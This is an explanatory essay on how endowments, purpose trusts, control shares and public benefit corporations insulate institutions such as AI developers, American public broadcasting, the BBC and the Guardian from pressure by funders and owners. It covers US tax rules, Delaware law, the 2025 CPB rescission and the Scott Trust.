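# Endowments and trusts as protection for AI developers against funders and owners

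## How endowments and trusts are meant to protect an institution

An endowment is a fund that an institution keeps invested so that the returns pay its costs each year. A trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property or rights and must use them for a stated person or purpose. Universities have long covered part of their costs from endowments, and trusts or foundations control newspapers, drug makers and breweries. Recently, several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed or adopted similar structures, arguing that a company under ordinary investor control might put profit ahead of safety.

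Whoever can withdraw an institution's money, replace its leaders or rewrite its charter can change what it does, whatever its founders intended. Insulation is the degree to which an institution can refuse a funder, owner or government without losing its money, leaders or legal existence. Endowments and trusts provide partial insulation because they block only some kinds of pressure.

### The channels of pressure

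Annual funding is the most familiar way to influence an institution. A government, donor or parent company that pays every year can pay less next year, and the threat of a cut is usually enough to get the recipient's attention. An endowment removes this influence to the extent that its returns cover the institution's costs. A trust does not remove it, because even trustees who hold every vote in a company still need money to pay its staff.

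In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. If a trust or foundation appoints the directors instead, investors lose this power. An endowment does not take it away, because a hostile new board would also control the fund. The protection a trust or foundation offers depends heavily on who picks its trustees. Many have a self-perpetuating board, whose members choose their own successors. This keeps outsiders from filling the board with their allies, but also makes it hard for them to fix a bad board.

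A sale of the company can bring in an owner with different aims. Directors normally have to approve a merger, so a trust that appoints most of them can usually block one, at least while the company has money. MPower Financing, a student-loan company, ran short of cash in early 2025 and was close to breaching the minimum-cash terms of its debts. A committee of independent directors looked for other offers, then accepted financing from two existing lenders that let the lenders raise their combined holding from about 25 per cent of the common stock to nearly 85 per cent (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). A cash reserve would probably have helped MPower more at that point than a trust.

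Endowments and trusts are both subject to law and regulation. American private foundations pay a 1.39 per cent tax on net investment income under the U.S. Code's *Excise tax based on investment income*, and Congress can change the rate. State legislatures can also alter existing trusts. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, approved in August 2025, revised the rules on who may enforce certain trusts and applied them to trusts "whenever created".

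A company that rents its computers from one supplier, or sells most of its output to one customer, also has to take that firm's wishes seriously. Endowment income can keep the company going for a while after it loses a customer, but the company cannot use it to force a supplier to sell. A trust does not change the company's contracts with either.

Employees whose pay includes stock are easy to overlook as a source of pressure because they are inside the institution. They gain when the company grows and may lose a good deal when directors hold back a product. A trust can deny them the votes to replace the directors, but neither a trust nor an endowment can stop them from resigning together. In a business that depends on scarce skills, the threat of resignation may give them more influence than votes would.

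### The legal forms

A simple example of an endowment is a gift made to a university in 1950 whose returns still pay a professor's salary. In a simple trust, a parent might leave shares to a trustee, who must spend the dividends on a child's schooling. Companies use more elaborate structures, most of which combine two or more legal forms.

A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiary who can enforce it. For example, a purpose trust manages the American clothing company Patagonia to keep its production environmentally sustainable, while a separate nonprofit holds the rights to its profits. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) attributes this separation of voting rights from profit rights to tax considerations.

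A foundation-owned company, such as the Danish brewer Carlsberg, is one whose controlling votes belong to a foundation with no private owners. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish two reasons for owning a company this way. Some foundations want profits to spend on research or other charitable work. Others want control of the business itself, for example so that it hires disadvantaged workers or develops a new technology responsibly. Eldar and Ørberg argue that when the foundation wants income, the company maximises its cash flow much as its competitors do. This matters when foundation-owned companies are cited as precedents, because a company owned for income may be well protected from outside shareholders and still act no more cautiously than they would have wanted.

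A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The AI developer Anthropic is one, and its stated benefit is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

A control share belongs to a special class of stock that carries the right to appoint directors and little or no right to profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as the company's outside counsel, describes Anthropic's Class T stock, held by a purpose trust, as stock of this kind. Companies create a special class to protect control from dilution. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Engadget in *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* that a nonprofit with most of a company's ordinary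 shares would be in charge "at least for a while". Each time the company issues new stock to raise money, that majority shrinks. A class with a fixed right to elect most of the board keeps its power however many other shares the company sells.

Any of these forms may also contain an override, a rule that lets shareholders, founders or a legislature change or remove the protection. A control share that a shareholder vote can cancel gives weaker protection than one that only its holder can give up, even if the two look the same from day to day.

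### Who can enforce the duties

A duty protects an institution only if someone can sue over a breach. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiary can sue the trustee, as a child might if the trustee failed to pay her school fees. A charity has no owner, and its beneficiaries are the public or some large part of it, so enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used this authority in October 2025 to attach conditions to the restructuring of the AI developer OpenAI. But attorneys general have many other responsibilities, and a member of the public who dislikes a charity's decision generally cannot sue in their place.

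The person who drafts a purpose trust largely decides who can sue. Under the Delaware Code, the trust's terms may name an "enforcer" and may give that person, or someone else, the exclusive right to bring a case. If the terms name nobody, or the last enforcer becomes unwilling or unable to serve, the Court of Chancery (Delaware's business court) can appoint one. Unless the terms rule it out, someone with a particular interest in the trust's purpose may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but an interest shared by the whole public is not enough. Unless the terms say otherwise, modifying the trust by consent requires the written agreement or non-objection of every serving enforcer, but not of any beneficiary.

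The choice of enforcer therefore deserves as much attention as the wording of the purpose. If only the company and its investors have standing, they can sue trustees who neglect the investors' interests, but no outsider can make timid trustees use their powers. Anthropic's trust agreement, as Morley and colleagues describe it, gives standing to the company and to groups of its larger, long-term stockholders. A control share does not solve this by itself, because it gives its holder the right to appoint directors, while any duty to choose them well has to come from the trust.

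Public benefit corporations rely on shareholders for enforcement. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, plaintiffs can sue over the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the shares. For a listed company, the threshold is the lesser of 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million of stock. At an unlisted company worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would therefore need roughly $2 billion of stock. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. They must report on the benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders, unless the company's charter or bylaws require publication.

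The legal standard is also lenient. A director meets it by making an informed, disinterested decision, unless it is one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

MPower was a public benefit corporation, and some of its stockholders sued over the lenders' deal. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors who sell control must seek the highest value reasonably available for shareholders, a rule known as the Revlon duty after a 1986 case. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery held that this rule does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation. Greco and Guarnera report that the court then dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was independent and had not challenged how it balanced the other interests. The court left open whether it might review the reasonableness of such a balance in another case. Directors of such a corporation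 can therefore turn down the best offer for the sake of the stated benefit, but the ruling does not require them to, and directors who owe their seats to investors may be reluctant to.

### How large an endowment must be

The size of endowment that an institution needs follows from two numbers, its annual cost C and its payout rate s, which is the share of the fund that it spends each year:

E = C / s

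A body that costs $45 million a year and spends 4.5 per cent of its fund needs $45 million / 0.045, or $1 billion. At 4 per cent it would need $1.125 billion, and at 5 per cent $900 million. Payout rates commonly fall between 4 and 5 per cent because the fund has to grow as fast as costs do. If investments return 7 per cent a year and costs rise by 2.5 per cent, the institution can spend about 4.5 per cent without reducing the fund's real value. American private foundations have less freedom to choose a rate, because they must distribute 5 per cent of their net investment assets each year for charitable purposes, according to guidance from the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency.

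An endowment's income rises and falls with the markets. If the $1 billion fund loses a fifth of its value, the same payout rate yields $36 million, and the institution has to cut $9 million, overspend or go back to a funder. The fund must also grow in proportion to the budget. Each additional $1 billion of annual cost requires about $22 billion more in the fund, which is the main obstacle to endowing a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A fund of $500 million would still let the body in the example pay half its costs and give it time to look for a new funder if the old one withdrew.

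A fund's total value can overstate how much independence it gives an institution. A common reason is that some gifts are restricted, meaning the donor has tied them to a particular use, such as a building or a field of study. If donors have restricted $700 million of the $1 billion, the institution can spend only $13.5 million of the yearly income as it likes. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) bars changes to a trust's purpose except by set legal routes, such as the one for a purpose that has become unlawful. This stops a later board from quietly redirecting the money, but it also means that a large restricted fund may not help an institution that wants to refuse a demand from someone else.

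Concentration is a more serious difficulty for foundations that own companies. If the whole $1 billion is stock in a single company that pays no dividend, the foundation must sell shares, and perhaps give up votes, to raise its $45 million. If the company does badly, the foundation's income drops just when both of them need money. A foundation that is supposed to restrain the company also loses money each time it does so. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) raises this concern about OpenAI's nonprofit parent, most of whose wealth is a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI. It contrasts the arrangement with California in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers could become for-profit companies only after their charitable assets had gone to new foundations whose boards were separate from the insurers.

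Eldar and Ørberg defend holding a single company instead of a diversified portfolio. American foundations' duty of prudence ordinarily requires them to diversify, but a diversified portfolio falls when the whole market falls, which is also when donations decline. A company with a strong consumer brand or patented medicines may provide steadier income through a recession. This argument seems right for a mature business with reliable profits, but much less persuasive for a young company that still loses money. Even with a mature business, the foundation replaces its dependence on donors and markets with dependence on one company.

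### The American limit on foundations that own businesses

Carlsberg's structure would be hard to copy in the United States, where *Internal Revenue Code § 4943* taxes the "excess business holdings" of private foundations. Broadly, a private foundation is a charity that gets most of its money from one donor or a small group. It may hold 20 per cent of a company's voting stock, minus the percentage held by "disqualified persons", who include the foundation's managers, its substantial contributors and those contributors' families. If these insiders own 12 per cent, the foundation may own 8. The combined limit rises to 35 per cent if the foundation can show that unrelated people effectively control the company, and the foundation may hold up to 2 per cent however much the insiders own.

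The penalties make it impractical for a foundation to keep its excess stock. If a foundation owns 60 per cent of a $1 billion company, all the stock carries votes and no insiders hold any of the rest, its excess is 40 per cent of the company, or $400 million. The initial tax is $40 million for each year, which is 10 per cent of the excess. If the foundation still has not sold the excess when the taxable period closes, it owes a further 200 per cent, or $800 million. A foundation that receives the stock as a gift has five years to sell the excess, and the IRS can allow five more if the gift is unusually large and complex.

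Congress adopted the rule in 1969 to make it harder for individuals to keep control of a business by moving it into a foundation, as the IRS explains. It was aimed at founders, and its effect on insulation from investors is a by-product. Consistent with that aim, a private foundation may hold unlimited non-voting stock so long as insiders own no more than 20 per cent of the votes. It can therefore collect most of a company's profits but cannot control the company, which is the reverse of what a control share offers. The limit also does not apply to a business that is functionally related to the foundation's charitable work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Taxes on Excess Business Holdings* expressly excludes the foundation's need for the profits as a basis for that relation.

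An exception dates from February 2018. The foundation behind Newman's Own, a company that has given all its profits to charity since 1982, had campaigned for it for years, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Newman's Own Foundation Pushes Through Exception* (2018). A private foundation may now own a business outright if it meets these conditions in the U.S. Code:

- The foundation holds 100 per cent of the voting stock throughout the year, and it acquired its whole interest by some means other than purchase.
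- Within 120 days of the end of the year, the business pays the foundation an amount equal to its net operating income, after setting aside a reasonable reserve.
- No substantial contributor to the foundation, and no member of a contributor's family, is a director, officer, employee or contractor of the business or has a loan from it.
- Most of the foundation's board members are neither directors or officers of the business nor relatives of a substantial contributor.

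Bloomberg Tax's *Newman's Own Exception to Excess Business Holdings Rule* warns that other foundations might find these conditions insurmountable. They probably are for a company that needs outside capital, because new investors could not have votes and the foundation would have first claim on the profits. A founder who gave the company to the foundation also could not keep working at the company.

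Most nonprofits that control large American businesses avoid being private foundations. *Internal Revenue Code § 509* treats every charity as a private foundation unless it fits one of four categories. The first covers churches, schools, hospitals and charities with broad public support. The second covers organisations that receive more than a third of their support from gifts, grants and fees, mostly from people who are not insiders, and no more than a third from investment income. The other two cover organisations that support other public charities and organisations that test products for public safety. Charities in all four categories are public charities, and the 20 per cent limit does not apply to them, although Congress extended it to some supporting organisations in 2006. Public charities also do not have to pay out 5 per cent a year. The OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public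 charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*.

The investment-income test can prevent a charity from both relying on an endowment for its income and controlling a company. A charity that lives on its endowment's dividends and interest fails the test. Unless it fits another category, as a university does, it becomes a private foundation and may no longer control a company. These rules do not apply to a purpose trust that is not a charity, which helps to explain why such a trust holds Patagonia's voting shares.

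Eldar and Ørberg think American law is badly targeted. It places strict limits on private foundations but lets other nonprofits control businesses with few safeguards against the influence of outside investors. In their view, the law should focus less on a nonprofit's independence from its founders and donors, and more on its independence from investors in the company it controls.

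## Public broadcasting: the American trust fund that was never created, and the BBC's charter

Public broadcasters often depend on funding from the politicians their journalists cover. In 1967 a private commission proposed an earmarked tax and a trust fund to protect American public television from political pressure. Congress set up a corporation to distribute the money but never created the trust fund, and in 2025 it took the money back. The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) has a royal charter and receives a fee that households pay, but ministers control the renewal of the charter and the size of the fee.

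### The plan of 1967

American educational television had very little money in the 1960s. Its 119 stations spent $62 million in the 1967 fiscal year, and viewers' subscriptions supplied only 8 per cent of their funds, according to *Financing Public Broadcasting*, an article from about 1969 by Hyman Goldin. Goldin had been executive secretary of the Carnegie Commission on Educational Television, a 15-member panel created in 1965 by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large foundation.

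The Carnegie Commission's *Public Television* (1967) called for a nonprofit, nongovernmental corporation that would pay for programmes without running any stations. Its federal money would come from a manufacturers' excise tax on television sets, starting at 2 per cent and rising to at most 5. The commission expected the tax to raise about $40 million in the first year and eventually $100 million a year. The Treasury would credit the revenue to a trust fund, and the corporation could draw on it without an annual appropriation from Congress.

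A federal trust fund of this kind is an account that a statute reserves for a particular use. It is not a trust in the ordinary legal sense, because no independent trustee holds the money. Nor would it have been an endowment, because the corporation would have spent the revenue as it came in. An endowment paying out 4.5 per cent a year would have needed about $2.2 billion at the start to produce $100 million annually. A tax would have avoided that initial cost but left Congress in control of the source of the money.

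*Public Television* proposed a trust fund that would supply only about half of the federal money. The other half, about $90 million a year for buildings and running costs, would go through the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and the usual appropriations. At a Senate hearing recorded in NET's *Senate Communications Subcommittee Hearings* (1967), the subcommittee's chairman, John Pastore, asked how a station could make programmes if the department cut off its operating money. James Killian, who chaired the commission behind the plan, replied that programming was the most sensitive part and that the private corporation would handle it. Pastore had the stronger argument. Goldin explains that the department had already refused to handle the operating money while the bill was being drafted, because it saw how closely that money was connected to programme money. The bill before the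 senators gave the task to the corporation instead.

Killian also told the senators that Congress would keep its "ultimate power", since it could repeal the tax if the corporation took a course that Congress thought fundamentally against the public interest. He presented this as a way to reconcile a free broadcaster with Congress's control of public spending. But he would not accept annual review, and said the plan would have failed if Congress approved the tax but kept that procedure.

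Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News who was advising the Ford Foundation, doubted that even a trust fund would protect news well enough. He wanted to fund news and current affairs with revenue from a nonprofit satellite company, which would charge commercial networks to carry their programmes. He also worried that each possible tax would meet its own organised opposition, until Congress compromised by using general funds.

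### Why Congress left the fund out

Friendly's second prediction was accurate. President Lyndon Johnson's administration adopted most of the commission's proposals but put off deciding on long-term funding. It asked Congress to create the corporation with start-up funds from general appropriations and promised a financing plan within a year. According to Goldin, this suited everyone because it allowed quick progress. The Public Broadcasting Act, passed in November 1967, created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), but the financing plan never became law.

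The Treasury objected to earmarked taxes in principle because they leave a government less free to move money as its needs change. There was also no exact precedent for earmarking a tax for a private body, although Congress had long earmarked taxes for the highway fund and made grants to Howard University. The tax on television sets also fell more heavily on poorer families relative to their incomes. Goldin thought this objection was weak because a 5 per cent tax came to between $5 and $16 a set, or at most about $2 for each year of the set's life.

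Economists who agreed on the need for a trust fund disagreed about how to fund it. Joseph Pechman of the Brookings Institution preferred a 1 per cent tax on long-distance communications. Dick Netzer of New York University thought sales of television sets were too unstable a source of revenue, and proposed a tax of about 4 per cent on commercial broadcasters' revenue, plus a charge for using the airwaves. By 1969 the United States had a new president, and the Vietnam War had made any new tax harder to pass.

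Congress also changed how the corporation's board was chosen. The commission had wanted twelve directors, six appointed by the president with the Senate's consent and six chosen by the first six. Under the Act, the president appointed all fifteen directors with the Senate's consent, and no more than eight could belong to one party. This removed much of the board's protection, because a president could eventually replace every director instead of directly filling only half the seats.

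Annual appropriations caused trouble almost at once, mostly without political malice. The Act authorised $9 million for the corporation for 1968, but the appropriations committees gave it $5 million. The outgoing Johnson administration recommended $20 million for fiscal 1970, and Richard Nixon's administration cut the request in half. Both houses voted to restore the authorisation, but the appropriations committees still had to approve the money, and Goldin expected them to provide less.

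### The 1972 veto and money voted in advance

In June 1972 Nixon vetoed a bill that would have authorised $155 million over two years for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB). His public explanation was that CPB was drawing power away from local stations. Internal papers the government released in 1979 showed that the White House was also angry about news and current affairs programmes it thought hostile. CPB's president resigned within weeks of the veto. By early 1973 CPB's board, which now had a majority of Nixon appointees, had stopped paying for most national current affairs programmes.

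The veto did this much damage because CPB needed a new law to get any money. With a standing tax, revenue would have kept arriving until Congress repealed the tax, and Nixon faced a Democratic Congress that had just voted to give CPB more. The trust fund would probably have protected CPB's money in 1972, but not its board.

Congress responded to the problem in 1975 by authorising funding for five years at a time. Its appropriations committees also began to make advance appropriations, which are approved in one fiscal year for spending in a later one, and eventually settled on approving them two years ahead. Legislators angry about a programme could therefore refuse money only for a year well in the future, and an election would probably come first.

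Congress could take back money it had already voted only by passing another law, called a rescission. In 1995, soon after Republicans won both houses, it rescinded roughly $90 million that it had promised CPB for 1996 and 1997. The corporation survived with a smaller budget. After that, anyone relying on advance appropriations had reason to think that they only delayed cuts, and that a determined majority could remove even that delay.

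### The second Carnegie plan and later bills

The Carnegie Corporation appointed a second commission in 1977. Its report, *A Public Trust* (1979), concluded that the system invented in 1967 "did not work, or at least not very well", and that CPB could not lead it.

The proposed Public Telecommunications Trust, a nonprofit corporation with nine trustees, would have replaced CPB. The president would choose each trustee from a list drawn up by a panel under the Librarian of Congress. Most of the panel's members would come from public institutions in the arts, sciences and humanities, and two would come from public broadcasting. Trustees would serve staggered nine-year terms and could not be reappointed, so they would have no reason to please a president to win a second term. If one seat came up each year, a president would fill four seats in one term and eight in two, so the plan would have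 slowed political control of the board without ruling it out.

Inside the Trust, a Program Services Endowment with its own 15-member board would pay for programmes. An outside panel would propose the board's first members. After that, the board would nominate candidates for its own vacancies, and the trustees could appoint only from those nominations. The board would be close to self-perpetuating, and there would be two layers of appointment between the president and decisions about programmes.

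Despite its name, the programme endowment would have had no invested capital. The government would pay stations two dollars for every three they raised elsewhere, and the endowment would automatically receive half the amount the stations got. If stations raised $570 million in 1985, they would get $380 million of federal money and the endowment would get $190 million. This formula leaves little room for bargaining over particular programmes, as long as Congress pays what it requires.

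But the commission had given up the earmarked tax. It recommended general revenues as the main source of funding, with a fee on users of the airwaves to offset part of the cost. This was the weakest point in the plan, because the formula and the nominating panels could protect programme makers from a president who wanted to choose programmes, but not from a Congress that declined to pay. The fee also faced determined opposition from commercial broadcasters, who had fought a similar one in a 1978 House bill. Congress never replaced CPB, although the corporation set up a separate programme fund in 1980.

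The idea of a trust fund returned whenever federal money looked unsafe. In 1996 Jack Fields, the Republican chairman of the House telecommunications subcommittee, introduced a Public Broadcasting Self-Sufficiency Act, which would have set up a trust fund to move public broadcasting away from annual federal support. It did not pass. In the 2000s Newton Minow, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Lawrence Grossman, a former president of PBS, the public television network, campaigned for a trust financed by auctions of the airwaves. The trust would mainly have funded digital education and research rather than stations' running costs. Congress authorised a small research centre in 2008 but gave it no share of the auction money.

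### The rescission of 2025

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding PBS and NPR, the national radio network. He accused both of bias against conservatives, which they denied. He then asked Congress to rescind about $1.1 billion it had already approved for CPB for fiscal years 2026 and 2027. Under a 1974 law, the Senate can pass a rescission requested by the president with a simple majority, rather than the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. The Senate passed the rescission package in July by 51 votes to 48, and the House gave final approval by 216 to 213.

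CPB had planned for hard bargaining rather than abolition. According to Radio Ink's *Harrison on CPB’s Final Act*, its chief executive, Patricia Harrison, said at the last board meeting that "few believed that any administration would seek to eliminate" public media. The corporation laid off most of its staff in autumn 2025 and announced on 5 January 2026 that it would dissolve. The Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026) dates the board's unanimous vote to 10 December, but an Associated Press story in MPR News' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026) dates it to the day of the announcement.

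The directors could have kept CPB as a shell until a friendlier Congress returned. They voted to dissolve it because a dormant corporation "could have become vulnerable to future political manipulation or misuse", according to a press release quoted in TV Technology's *Board Votes to Dissolve Corporation for Public Broadcasting*. They also feared that staff and directors would face bad-faith lawsuits. The fear of political misuse was reasonable, since the president appoints CPB's directors and Trump had already tried to remove three of them in April 2025. A shell with a recognised name and a new board might have harmed public broadcasters more than having no corporation at all, but a future Congress that wants to resume funding will now have to create or choose another channel for the money.

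Public broadcasters won in court on 31 March 2026, when a federal judge, Randolph Moss, permanently blocked two provisions of the executive order (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump's directive cutting off funding for NPR and PBS*). He held that the order violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because it singled out NPR and PBS and barred them from every federal programme because of what they had said. The ruling covers grants from agencies such as the Department of Education, which had scrapped $23 million for children's programmes. It left the rescission in place (Stelter, 2026, *Federal judge rules Trump order ending NPR and PBS funding was unconstitutional*), so it did not restore most of the money, which Congress had already removed by statute.

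### How the stations have fared

*One year ago Congress killed the CPB* (McBride, 2026) reports that American public media runs on about $3.2 billion a year, of which federal grants had supplied about 16 per cent. That share varied widely. NPR got less than 2 per cent of its revenue directly from the federal government and public radio stations got 8 to 10 per cent on average, while some small stations lost half their revenue. By July 2026 stations and networks had laid off more than 500 people, according to a count by the newsletter SemiPublic cited in KIOS's *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (2026). PBS laid off 15 per cent of its workforce.

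Donors replaced more of the lost federal money than many managers had expected. *In South Dakota, public media endures* (Folkenflik, 2026) reports that South Dakota Public Broadcasting lost $2.3 million in federal funds and then raised a record $8 million privately. Before much of that money arrived, it had laid off seven of its 11 journalists. It could not easily cut elsewhere because, to keep its state funding, it had promised to continue televising the legislature and high-school sports and arts competitions.

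WNIN in Evansville, Indiana, lost about $1.5 million, or roughly half its budget, when the state and Congress both withdrew their money. Members then gave slightly more than $1 million, but this was only about 40 per cent above the usual level, so the additional giving was about $300,000. Layoffs of a fifth of the staff and an emergency grant covered part of the rest. The station expects to end the year with a surplus and has not needed the $770,000 it had expected to draw from a reserve.

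Folkenflik (2026) reports in *A year after Trump funding cuts, public media finds support from audiences* that KSUT, a rural station in southwestern Colorado, lost 20 per cent of its annual funds. Listeners gave enough for the station to avoid any cuts and put $100,000 into its first endowment. At a payout rate of 4.5 per cent, that would produce $4,500 a year. The solar panels that KSUT bought with other donations should save it about $43,000 a year. For a small station, lower running costs may protect independence more than a small endowment does. KSUT also gets federal money through the Bureau of Indian Affairs because it serves tribal audiences.

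Philanthropies set up a Public Media Bridge Fund to keep the most exposed stations open. It had raised about $87 million and stabilised 186 stations, according to the Associated Press' *Public Media Co's bridge fund for nonprofit radio stations*. McBride counts 74 organisations that received $26 million over the year. Both counts are probably right, since one organisation can run several stations. The grants are short-term, and managers doubt that the donations will last. Jennifer Ferro, who runs KCRW in Los Angeles, told KIOS that giving was beginning to "float back down" to its earlier level. Donations have also come disproportionately from large donors in large cities, while the small and medium-sized gifts that rural stations rely on have declined.

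Some of the remaining pressure comes from the universities that hold many stations' licences. Trustees of Pensacola State College in Florida voted to stop carrying PBS programmes from July 2026. As the licence holder, the college could do this even though the station's foundation had raised $5 million from donors and wanted to spend it on PBS fees. The foundation is now suing the college for access to the money.

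### The BBC's charter and licence fee

The BBC exists under a Royal Charter, which the monarch grants on ministers' advice. The first took effect in 1927, and the present one expires at the end of 2027. Charters have usually lasted about ten years, after which the BBC has to persuade the government of the day to renew its legal existence. The charter makes the BBC much harder to abolish between renewals, but as the end approaches, the BBC's leaders have a strong reason not to quarrel with the government that will write the next one.

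Most of the BBC's money comes from the licence fee, which a household must pay to watch live television on any channel or to use BBC iPlayer. The fee was £174.50 a year in 2025 and raised about £3.8 billion. Like the Carnegie tax, it funds the broadcaster by charging viewers. But ministers set the amount, and the receipts go into the government's general account before Parliament votes them back to the BBC each year. In practice, governments have exerted influence by setting the fee rather than by interfering with the annual vote.

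They did so in October 2010, when a new coalition government was finishing a round of spending cuts. In a few days of private talks, the BBC accepted a six-year freeze of the licence fee at £145.50. It also agreed to pay for the World Service, its international arm, which the Foreign Office had funded, and for most of the costs of S4C, the Welsh-language channel. Ministers had earlier pressed the BBC to take over the cost of the state's free licences for people over 75, and BBC managers thought this deal was better.

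A House of Commons committee warned in February 2015 that closed negotiations of this kind could compromise the BBC's independence. That July, after another few days of private talks, the government made the BBC pay for the over-75s' licences after all. This was expected to cost about £750 million a year by 2020, close to a fifth of licence-fee income. In return, ministers agreed to let the fee rise with inflation. The BBC later limited free licences to pensioners on low incomes, and so took the public blame for cutting a benefit that the government had created.

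The BBC Trust, which governed the BBC from 2007 to 2017, took part in both settlements and could do little to prevent them. The 2006 charter used the word "trust" only colloquially, and the Trust's members did not hold the BBC's property as legal trustees. They set strategy and supervised the executives, but they had no money of their own that would let them refuse a bad offer, and the monarch appointed them on ministers' advice. Critics also complained that the Trust was both the BBC's champion and its regulator. In April 2017 the government abolished the Trust and gave regulation to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and management to a single board of up to 14 members. Ministers control the selection of the chair and have a role in choosing four members for the nations of the United Kingdom. The BBC chooses the others, which gives it more say over its board than CPB ever had.

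Since 2017 the government has settled the licence fee for about five years at a time, which is more regular but has not ended the pressure on the BBC. In 2022 ministers froze the fee at £159 for two years while inflation was high. In December 2025 the government opened the current charter review with a consultation on reforming the licence fee and raising more money commercially, with options including advertising and subscription. It planned to publish firm proposals in 2026. The BBC has kept its charter and most of its income for almost a century, but it has lost a series of negotiations over money, usually with little time to prepare and no other source of income of comparable size.

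### Whether the trust fund would have survived 2025

Supporters of an earmarked tax can point to how narrow the 2025 votes were. The rescission would have failed if two more senators had voted against it. The fast procedure cancels spending authority, so Congress might have used it to rescind money already in a trust fund, but would have needed different legislation to repeal the tax. Public broadcasting was also only about a ninth of a $9 billion package that was mostly foreign aid. A separate vote to repeal a tax that had paid for children's television for 58 years would have been more conspicuous, as Goldin expected in 1969, and a few legislators might have resisted it.

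He also hoped that reliable money would let public broadcasting grow and win broader support. The fund's 1967 target of $100 million a year is roughly $950 million in 2025 prices, compared with the $535 million that CPB received. With that much more money, the system might have had larger audiences in rural states, and so more defenders in Congress.

The other side of the argument seems stronger, judging by how Congress behaved in 2025. Besides the rescission, the same majorities passed a large tax and spending law that July through budget reconciliation, which also requires only a simple majority in the Senate. Such laws routinely change taxes. Repeal would have cut a tax and ended a programme that the president disliked, and few members would have decided their vote on so large a bill by that provision alone. CPB's supporters campaigned for months, but public attention did not save it.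 The court ruling offers little protection, because judges are usually reluctant to strike down an apparently neutral repeal because of legislators' motives.

The tax might also have become inadequate long before 2025. Netzer had warned that sales of sets were an unstable base. Sets have since become much cheaper relative to incomes, and many people watch on phones and computers, which the tax would not have covered. Each attempt to extend it would have sent public broadcasting back to Congress to negotiate, much as the BBC negotiates over its fee.

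The fund would probably not have survived a president and two houses of Congress that all wanted to end it. It would have been far more useful in 1969 and 1972, when the threat came from tight budgets and from a president acting against Congress. It is harder to judge whether the fund would have helped against the cuts of 1995, since Congress could also have cut an earmarked tax.

An invested endowment in private hands would have been harder to take back than a tax, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. To replace CPB's $535 million a year at a 4.5 per cent payout rate, the endowment would have needed about $11.9 billion. Congress would also have had to hand over the capital and give up the right to recall it, which Killian had assured senators they would keep.

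## Two endowed institutions: the Guardian and Harvard

The Guardian, a British newspaper, and Harvard University each have a large, privately controlled investment fund, which American public broadcasters never got. The Guardian has used its fund mainly to get through declines in print sales and advertising. Harvard's fund is dozens of times larger, and the university has relied on it since April 2025 in a dispute with the federal government.

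### The Scott Trust

The trust behind the Guardian began partly as a way to avoid a tax. C. P. Scott, the paper's owner and its editor for 57 years, died in January 1932. His son Edward, who had succeeded him as editor, drowned that April. That left another son, John Russell Scott, in charge of the paper, then called the Manchester Guardian, and the more profitable Manchester Evening News. He feared that death duties, the inheritance tax of the time, would one day force a sale of the papers, perhaps to a proprietor who would abandon their liberal politics. In 1936 he gave trustees his shares and his right to dividends.

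Scott replaced the trust with a new one in 1948 because changes in the law seemed to have made the original liable to tax. He also gave up his sole right to appoint trustees, who have chosen their own successors ever since. When he died soon afterwards, the tax authorities claimed death duties anyway and dropped the claim only after three years of argument.

In 2008 the trustees moved the assets to a company, The Scott Trust Limited. English law limits the life of most private trusts, whereas a company can continue indefinitely. This company's constitution forbids it to pay dividends. The Scott Trust is therefore no longer legally a trust, although it has kept the name and the purpose. The Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) give that purpose as securing "the financial and editorial independence of the Guardian in perpetuity". The board had 12 directors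 in 2025, including the editor-in-chief, a Guardian journalist and a member of the Scott family. It fills its own vacancies and appoints the editor, so no investor, advertiser or minister can replace the directors or the editor.

The Scott Trust's weak point is enforcement. It is not a charity, so no charity regulator supervises it, and readers and employees have no obvious right to sue if it departs from its purpose. If the directors misread that purpose, probably nobody outside the company can correct them.

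### What the Guardian's endowment pays for

For its first seven decades the trust owned businesses but had no endowment. The Evening News supported the Guardian for much of that time, followed later by Auto Trader, a used-car magazine and website. In 2007 the trust's operating company, Guardian Media Group, sold a minority stake in Auto Trader's owner, Trader Media Group. According to the Scott Trust (2018), the company put £200 million of the proceeds into a diversified portfolio from mid-2008, during the financial crisis. Early in 2014 the company sold its remaining half of Trader Media for just over £600 million, which provided much of the present fund.

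Under Eldar and Ørberg's argument for holding a single mature company, the Guardian should have kept Auto Trader, and on price alone that would have been the better choice. Auto Trader joined the London stock market in 2015 at a value of more than £2 billion, so half of it would have been worth over £1 billion. But the Guardian had already lost its own classified advertising to the internet, so it had good reason not to depend on a single website for its income.

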